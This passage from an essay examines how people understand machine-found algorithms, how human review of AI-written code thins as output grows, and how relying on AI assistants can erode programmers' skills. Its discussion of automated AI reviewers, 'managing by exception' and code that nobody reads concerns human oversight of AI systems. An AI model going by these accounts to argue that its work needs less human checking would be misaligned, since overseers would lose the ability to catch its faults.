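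AlphaEvolve's result had other close predecessors. An earlier computer search had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. *The Approximate Bilinear Algorithm of Length 46 for Multiplication of 4x4 Matrices* (2014) gives an approximate method with 46. In a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention that a result similar to AlphaEvolve's had already been announced.

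Dumas and colleagues asked whether AlphaEvolve's method really needed complex numbers. Any method for multiplying matrices has many equivalent versions, which a mathematician can produce by changing the coordinates in which the matrices are written. For example, Strassen's method contains only whole numbers, but they show that a change of coordinates introduces the square root of −1 throughout while leaving the method essentially the same. For AlphaEvolve's method, they found a change that does the opposite, removing the complex numbers and leaving only fractions. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2.

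They also studied the method's symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that only shuffle its 48 products, much as rotating a square by 90 degrees moves its corners without changing the square. Mathematicians have used such symmetries to rebuild Strassen's method from first principles and to construct methods for larger matrices. But Dumas and colleagues write in the July 2026 version of their paper that the structural origins of these symmetries remain unclear.

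According to *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026), Li, Wang and Hu later turned the single method into a family by finding a formula with one adjustable number, *t*. The paper proves that every value of *t* except zero gives a correct method in any number system where 1 + 1 is not 0. It also proves that turning a member of the family into another 48-product method requires changing at least four products, not counting reordering and rescaling. People can now say precisely what the method does, when it is valid and which small changes are impossible, but they have not explained as simply why 48 products are enough.

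The method's practical value is limited. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, for a total of 252. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, for a total of 112. Using fewer multiplications reduces the total work only if the entries are themselves large matrices. The standard form of Strassen's method uses 7 multiplications and 15 additions at each level, and this version needs fewer operations than that only once the matrices are about a million entries wide.

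### When the rule is a neural network

All these artifacts came as code or formulas, with lines that people could delete and test. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) instead presents a neural network as the rule for teaching a game-playing agent from experience. The network takes in the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's future choices and predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning that anyone chose in advance.

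Oh and colleagues studied their rule mainly from the outside. They found that some of its predictions changed shortly before important events, such as a reward, and that it uses later predictions to set targets for earlier ones, as many hand-designed rules do. These findings explain some of what the rule does, but they don't reduce it to a short rule that someone could write down and modify. Chen and colleagues had argued in 2023 that training rules made of neural networks transfer poorly from small tasks to large ones. But Oh and colleagues' rule beat leading hand-designed rules on games not used in the search, so developers can no longer assume that an unreadable rule will also perform worse.

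People may still be able to learn from a network by studying examples of its behaviour. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred with ones it considered and rejected. They defined a "concept" as a pattern of activity inside the network that was consistently stronger or consistently weaker in the preferred sequences than in the rejected ones.

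The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of those remaining because the patterns could be described at least as well using human games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. For each one, they collected chess positions in which AlphaZero's choice depended on the concept.

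Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to find AlphaZero's move in 12 or 16 positions covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations but no description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
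| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent, improving on 8 of the 13 concepts, staying level on 3 and doing worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this split must give at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

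The grandmasters might also have improved without learning any particular concept, if seeing AlphaZero's solutions simply led them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions before the same final test could have checked for this. The researchers did run this comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of the right concept than from random positions.

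In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Asking what happens when one feature is missing gives a good explanation of this move, but the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the position has in common with others that illustrate the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4. People can evidently learn to use some of what a network has found before anyone can put it into words. That would help them choose a move, but not explain to a colleague when the idea stops working.

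### Who pays for the explanation

An artifact usually meets its metric before anyone starts explaining it. Google was already using Lion in its search-advertising system when Chen and colleagues published it in 2023. The proof about the limit on weights came a year later, and Yu and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, were still studying Lion's advantage over AdamW in 2026. Mathematicians at French public institutions removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method. In both cases a company paid for the search, and outsiders did much of the explaining. They could do so because the company had published the artifact, so they can't do the same for a kernel or training rule that a company keeps private.

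Some engineers prefer readable code, even if it performs slightly worse, because they can repair it, predict its behaviour and hand it to a colleague. Chen and colleagues deleted statements that made only a minimal difference and chose Lion partly for its simplicity. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training rules, likewise says Lion's compactness makes it easier to analyse, implement and compare. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that rules written as code are easier to deploy than neural networks, which are notoriously hard to verify against a specification.

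The opposing view is that competition rewards a result's score rather than an explanation of it. A company that waits for an explanation falls behind one that doesn't, and customers can measure speed more easily than understanding. The kernel studies of 2026 fit this view. Zhang, Yu and colleagues left most of the reading to model judges, and a kernel that costs a few dollars to find is hardly worth a week of a specialist's time.

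These cases don't show how much performance an engineer would give up for a result they can read. Chen and colleagues also preferred simpler rules because they expected them to work better on new tasks. The team that improved Google's job scheduling got better performance from readable code than from a neural network. Georgiev and colleagues did face a trade-off with their overlapping triangles, but they were exploring a mathematical problem, not building a product for customers. A better test would offer engineers a choice between a fast artifact they can't read and a slower one they can, and record which they put into service.

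Explanation is most likely to be funded when it also improves the score, as it did for the cap-set recipes. When a search stops making progress, a director can read the best program, which may suggest a restriction that makes the next search easier. She can also start with the steps that take little effort, such as having software delete redundant statements or switching off a part and running a few more tests. Proofs and teaching require specialists, so they are best saved for artifacts that will stay in use for years or whose central idea might work elsewhere.

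Even then, specialists can explain only a small share of what searches produce. Besides Lion, Chen and colleagues' searches found other training rules, some new and some with useful properties. The team listed these in an appendix and spent their effort on Lion.

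## Reviewing more changes than people can read

Specialists spent years studying the three lines of Lion, but most machine-written code is much easier to explain. It might add a button, fix a bug or change how a program stores dates, and a competent programmer who reads it can usually say what it does and how to modify it. If people don't understand code like this, it is most likely because nobody read it.

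### What a second reader is for

Programmers working on shared code usually submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposal that others can review before the change is added. The reviewer compares the old and new lines side by side, comments on particular lines, and then approves the change or asks for another version.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied this practice at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 people, sorting 570 review comments by subject, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those were mostly about minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work, and led to better solutions.

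Bacchelli and Bird call understanding the change the key aspect of reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites their study for the finding that it is also the main difficulty reviewers report. Even a short change can be hard to understand. If an author raises the time limit on a request from 30 seconds to 60, the reviewer can easily read the new line, but to judge it she has to know what else in the program is waiting for the response.

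When a person writes a change and another reviews it properly, two people understand it, and the author can answer the reviewer's questions. When an AI model writes the change, the person who submits it may not have read it, so the reviewer may be the only one who understands it. If she approves it carelessly, nobody may understand it. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI-written changes had given them more to review and had changed what they expected authors to tell them. Some added that this mattered most when nobody seemed accountable for a submission, or when the author merely repeated a tool's output.

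### When approval becomes a formality

An approval is informative only if the reviewer would have rejected a bad change. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the sound ones. If they also approve 30 per cent of the faulty ones, about 3 in 100 approved changes will be faulty. If they approve 90 per cent of the faulty ones, the figure is between 9 and 10, so review has barely reduced the share of faulty changes. A team can estimate how often its reviewers approve faulty changes by planting known faults in a few changes, counting how many pass review, and removing the faults before release.

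Reviewers may miss a planted fault because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. They may search a change less carefully if it has passed its tests and an AI reviewer has approved it. Or they may have too many changes to read. An experiment could separate these causes by giving reviewers the same faulty changes, showing an AI approval to only half the reviewers, and varying how much time they have. If those who see the approval miss more faults even when they have plenty of time, they are showing automation bias. If extra time is enough for reviewers to find the faults, the cause was their workload.

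The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More time won't help a reviewer who sees no reason to check, but making her accountable for the result might. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Company records contain only indirect signs that approval has become a formality, such as approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the change. Approval without comment is ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

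Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from a change they were still unsure about if AI had written it. Before approving an AI-written change, they cared more about independent reasoning than about tests or explanations. This is the opposite of automation bias, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not observe actual reviews.

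### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

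| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The typical pull request grew longer, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Part of the rise was company-wide, and He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

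The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore grew more than their percentage in the table. If the percentages and the 3.1-fold rise start from the same baseline, then for every 100 pull requests before the target there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number they didn't review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

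Most of the extra human reviews contained no comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

Automation bias doesn't seem to explain the change. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones, left about 9 per cent more comments on them, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. Like the practitioners in the survey, these reviewers treated AI-written code with at least as much suspicion as other code. The comparison is limited because the company decided what to label, and authors may have used AI for different kinds of work. It also doesn't show whether an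 AI reviewer's approval made people less careful, since both kinds of pull request received such approvals.

The timing of reviews fits an overloaded queue better. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours as volume grew and was still about 73 in 2026. But across all pull requests, delays shrank again in 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes to careful readers and let more through with an AI review or automatic approval, not because people read faster.

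*The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes the same problem in open-source software, where volunteers review changes from strangers. Ronacher, a programmer, writes that code used to take longer to write than to review, so reviewers could more or less keep up. When changes arrive faster than people can deal with them, the backlog grows without limit unless somebody restricts what comes in. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Another, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust, so that its maintainers can read all the new code that remains. A company that has promised to double its output can hardly do the same.

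### Flat merge and revert rates

None of this showed up in the company's usual measures of quality. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although they mention in a footnote that it drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy each author was.

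The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality, because it also depends on how strict the reviewers are. Reverts and later fixes are better evidence, since they depend on what happens after merging, and He and colleagues take them as a sign that quality did not suddenly collapse. But they warn that these measures miss undetected defects, serious incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

Suppose an AI model writes a new function to calculate delivery dates, although the program already has one. Both work, so nobody reverts the change, and the duplicate doesn't show up in the revert rate. A year later the company changes its delivery times, and an engineer who doesn't know about the second function updates only the first. A reviewer who knew the code would have caught the duplicate.

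More importantly for the person in charge, a change can be correct without anyone understanding it. Low revert rates show that the company managed for ten months with people reviewing a smaller share of its changes, but not how well its engineers could explain the program by the end.

### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public code. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared those from October 2025 through June 2026 with those from the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common.

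They recognised AI-written changes by three kinds of trace. Some tools name themselves as an author in the record of a change, some submit pull requests from their own accounts, and others give each piece of work a name that starts with the tool's name. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of pull requests carried such a trace. The true share must be higher, since some tools leave no trace and some projects erase the record when they merge a change.

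The researchers counted 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call the people behind these accounts "fleet operators" and assume these people use automation, but they did not check what the pull requests contained.

| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
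|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

The chance of getting a human review hardly changed for ordinary authors. AI-assisted pull requests were somewhat less likely to get one than others, but the gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors, so it seems to come from a few busy repositories. The drop for high-volume accounts is also smaller than it looks. In repositories that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44 per cent of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

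Comments per line changed much more. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests received 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines as ordinary pull requests had in early 2024, and those without detected AI use received 46 per cent as many. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers had become less attentive.

It could also mean that reviewers were paying as much attention as before but had more code to cover. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 0.46 of their old level, the total number of comments would still have risen:

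2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

On this reading, reviewers wrote about 30 per cent more comments but spread them over nearly three times as much code, so each line got less attention even though reviewers had not disengaged.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different samples. The 2.83 covers everything submitted by 337 regular contributors, with or without AI. The 0.46 comes from a much larger group of authors and covers only merged and reviewed pull requests without detected AI use. The 95 per cent interval for the first figure is 2.10 to 3.64, which alone would put the result anywhere between 0.97 and 1.67. For contributors with detected AI use, the same calculation gives 3.02 × 0.36, or about 1.1.

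One set of figures, the monthly data published by Bodkin and colleagues, gives a slightly less comforting answer. Excluding high-volume accounts, the data imply that the average reviewed pull request received 1.45 comments on particular lines in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, while its average length grew from about 370 changed lines to about 640. Longer pull requests account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line, and the rest comes from reviewers leaving fewer comments on each pull request.

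Fewer comments don't always mean less attention, though. An AI reviewer may have already pointed out the small mistakes, and the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on. By October 2025, when only about 3 per cent of pull requests showed any trace of AI, the comment rate for the rest had already fallen to 72 per cent of its old level. Either many of those pull requests contained AI-written code that left no trace, or reviewers had less time for everyone's work.

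### Managing by exception at Anthropic

The change has gone further inside some AI companies. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading her colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share of it at the same speed.

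Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

This is good evidence that the automated reviewer is worth having. All of those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic was using at the time, so catching any of them is an improvement. But the test doesn't show that the tool can replace human reviewers, because it left out the bugs that people had caught, many of which the tool might have missed. The tool would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs that caused incidents, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it raises false alarms.

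Boris Cherny, who created the company's programming tool Claude Code, has described how the engineers' role is changing. In January 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), Claude tested every change he made to the web version of Claude Code by opening a browser and trying it out. His team could then concentrate on steering the work and reviewing the code. Engineers still read the code, but it was already in good shape by the time they did.

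In July he published an account of the steps organisations take as they adopt AI, and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and pushing towards step 4. Bodkin and colleagues summarise step 3 as a largely automated process in which AI reviews the changes and people manage "by exception only", intervening when something is flagged. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that people understand the result.

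Managing by exception depends on how well the system picks out the exceptions. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a week and 12 of them contain a serious fault. If the automated reviewer flags 4 of the 12, an engineer who reads only flagged changes will miss the other 8. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Even a perfect alarm would teach the engineer mostly about the parts of the program that go wrong and little about how the rest normally works, which she needs to know when she has to repair something. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. These are two people's impressions, but they come from companies whose engineers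 know more about such tools than almost anyone.

Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, gives its customers similar advice in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development. The playbook says that planning, reviewing, testing and releasing code still run at human speed, and that controls designed for human work no longer suit the work once AI writes the code. It recommends rebuilding the process around AI while keeping people "in the loop", which can mean anything from reading every line to answering an occasional alarm.

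### Letting tests replace the reader

Some teams no longer ask people to read code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Programmers disagreed about the idea online. Some criticised the quality of the code such methods had produced, and others wanted people to keep the final decision on merging or to review only certain aspects.

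Under a rule like StrongDM's, tests have to replace most of the checking that people did by reading code. They are most likely to succeed when a team *ports* a program, or rewrites it in another programming language. One example is the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust. The old version shows what the new one should do, so a team can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, much as a kernel check compares a kernel with PyTorch. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs. A team with good tests can therefore learn a lot about whether a port works without reading it line by line.

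But users of an old program often rely on details that nobody wrote down or tested, such as the order in which it reports two errors. A port can change these details and still pass every test.

Whether the developers still understand the program depends on how closely the port keeps the original's structure, which the tests don't measure. If the port follows the original function by function, most of what they knew about the old code will still be true of the new. If the AI system reorganised the program, they will have to learn the new code, even if both versions behave identically. A director who plans to leave a port unread should therefore insist that it keep the old structure, and ask a few developers to find and change something in it before they retire the original.

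### Nobody reads compiler output either

People who are comfortable with unread code can cite compilers as a precedent. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions that programmers almost never read. Programmers once wrote these instructions by hand, in assembly language, but stopped when programs became too large. On this view, AI models are the next step, and reading their code will soon seem as old-fashioned as reading a compiler's output.

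Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers. The definition of the programming language specifies what each line of source code means, so programmers can check a compiler's output against it. A compiler also applies the same rules to every program. Millions of programs test those rules every day, and correcting a mistake once corrects it for everyone.

The main reason for this comparison is that programmers keep the source code, a complete and readable description of what the program should do. They edit and recompile this code, so they can understand the program thoroughly without looking at the processor's instructions.

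A request to an AI model usually has none of these properties. Suppose a manager asks for a list of customers sorted by name. Somebody has to decide whether that means first names or surnames, where "Östberg" goes in relation to "Olsen", and what happens to customers with no name on file. A compiler doesn't have to make these choices, because the programmer has already made them in the source code. An AI model makes them while writing the program, and may choose differently if asked again. Only the code records all of these choices, so people who don't read it haven't read a full description of the program.

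Ronacher argues that the languages that replaced assembly let people write code faster but did not remove the core skill of engineering. Programmers still had to know that fetching data from memory takes time, and that a badly chosen method will be hopelessly slow on large amounts of data.

The comparison with compilers does hold for some machine-written code. A kernel that LARK has proved correct is much like a compiler's output, because the PyTorch reference serves as the source code and Lean checks that the kernel matches it, apart from rounding. An engineer can know what that kernel calculates without reading it. Most software has no such reference. A reference for matrix multiplication is one line long, but one for a payment system would have to include thousands of decisions about refunds, currencies and failed transfers. A company could write all that down and treat the code as disposable,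 but its engineers would then have to read and understand the reference instead.

### Choosing what people still read

A company that can't read every code change has to decide which ones to leave unread, or that will depend on how busy reviewers are when a change arrives. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, and keeping track of which code nobody reads any more.

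As with kernels, which changes people should read depends mostly on whether an engineer could undo the damage. People hardly need to read a change to a button's colour, but they do need to read code that deletes customers' records or handles passwords, however short it is.

Reading a random sample of unflagged changes also helps. If an engineer reads 60 of them carefully and finds no serious fault, the share of all unflagged changes with serious faults she would recognise is probably below 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for random tests of a kernel. This gives the company an independent check on its automated reviewer and lets the engineer see ordinary, working code as well as the exceptions.

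Every change should also have a named owner who must be able to explain it. The practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* valued clear statements of who owned an AI-written change. Naming an owner takes little effort, but it can become a formality, as approval can, unless someone occasionally asks the owner to explain the change.

### Whether it takes an agent

People were already reviewing a smaller share of the changes from high-volume accounts before coding agents became common. In early 2024, well before an AI system could plan and carry out a project, they reviewed about half of the pull requests from these accounts, compared with 77 per cent of those from other accounts. Nobody examined the contents of the high-volume accounts' changes, so some may have been routine updates that needed no careful reading.

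Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports the same conclusion. AI review overtook human review there within months of June 2025, but the company's own agents arrived only near the end of the study, in 2026. Until then, its developers mainly used two commercial tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Claude Code can carry out long tasks by itself, so the developers already had an agent, but they still largely chose the tasks.

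A narrow optimizer leaves people much less to read than its output suggests. AlphaEvolve may generate tens of thousands of programs in one search, but its user normally keeps one and needs to read only that one. The reading becomes a problem again when searches are so cheap that people run hundreds of them. At about $5 per kernel, a company could have a separate kernel for every operation on every type of processor, and paying people to read them all would cost far more than finding them.

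The damage comes from a tool that writes faster than people can read and lets them submit the result without understanding it. Agents make this worse because they produce more changes and can make changes that no person asked for. A developer who tells Claude Code to fix a bug at least knows why the fix exists, but at Cherny's step 4, where Claude starts most of the agents, there may be nobody who does.

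If engineers lose understanding because they have too many changes to review, giving them an afternoon with each change they approved should restore it, because the code is still there and most of it is readable. Nobody has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues measured how much people commented, and He and colleagues measured how much they reviewed. Neither group measured what people understood, which is why Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations. The extra time would also help only engineers who can still follow unfamiliar code without the tool that wrote it.

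## Keeping the skill to understand while the tool does the work

One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They may not have read the code Claude wrote, in which case reading it would help, or they may have read it and been unable to follow it. Another employee had written no code for about five months, but we can't tell from that whether they still could.

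When the person responsible for a change can't explain it, a manager could find out why by giving that person and an equally experienced engineer who still writes code by hand a free afternoon each to study it without AI tools. If the person responsible can then explain the change, they just hadn't read it. If only the other engineer can, the person responsible has lost the skill or never had it. If neither can, the trouble is probably in the code.

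Losing a skill also differs from never learning it. Someone who programmed for ten years and then stopped may need only practice, while someone who has always had an AI assistant may need to be taught. Most of the experiments are about the second group.

### The operator who takes over when something breaks

People worried that automation erodes the skills it relies on long before AI coding tools existed. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, describes industrial plants where designers had automated whatever they knew how to automate and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

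Taking over from an automated process requires practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may be a beginner again. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

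Bainbridge made the same argument about knowledge. People recall things easily if they use them often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens. Without that experience, they won't understand or remember much of what they are taught in a classroom.

Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also usually automate decisions because the computer makes them better or faster than the operator, so the operator can't check each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

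Some people already worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Software companies may be in the same position now, since many of the engineers who review AI-written code learned by writing their own.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, not an experiment, and only some of it applies to research and programming. A plant operator may have seconds to react, but an engineer can usually go back to the previous version of a program and take her time, so fast reactions matter less to her. She still needs the knowledge, because the faults that reach her will increasingly be the ones her AI tools couldn't fix.

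### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI model helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. After a warm-up, each engineer used Trio to write two features and then took a quiz. Shen and Tamkin randomly chose which engineers could use an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. The engineers knew about the quiz in advance but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible.

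Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. The engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

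The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without the assistant made more mistakes and had to correct them, which Shen and Tamkin suspect is how they learned. That would fit Bainbridge's claim that people learn from feedback on their own actions.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
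|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

Half of these people therefore did about as well as the engineers who had no assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts were also faster than every other group except the four who handed over all the work. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

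The experiment shows people failing to acquire a skill, not experts losing one. The quiz came straight after the task, so nobody knows how long the difference lasted. But this assistant only answered requests in a sidebar, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents such as Claude Code to have a stronger effect.

### Experiments that disagree

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result from 29 students who wrote programs with AI help and 26 who wrote them without it. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those with it. In a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. But the AI group spent only about half as long on one task, and some may never have read the code they submitted, though they might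 have understood it if they had.

Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it, under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In an experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. However, in a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved their immediate work, but they later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it.

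The differences between these results may come from what people asked for. In Contractor and Reyes's study, participants who had the assistant explain concepts made most of the gains, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In the larger set of trials, the harm was mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin saw the same division. All three comparisons are weaker because people chose what to ask for.

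*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or people who found the puzzles difficult may have been more likely to ask.

Skilled people may also use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had been on teams for two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI tended to do better in it, even though they competed without AI. The likely reason is selection, since people who let AI do their practice for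 them rarely qualify.

### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

To see whether experts lose a skill when they rely on a tool, researchers have to test the experts without the tool after they have used it for a while. The best-known attempt involves colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

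Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Over roughly the first three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined on days when the system was off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

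The study was observational, and the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could make a large difference. They also didn't compare the results with those from centres that never introduced the system.

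The result is harder to interpret because, with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

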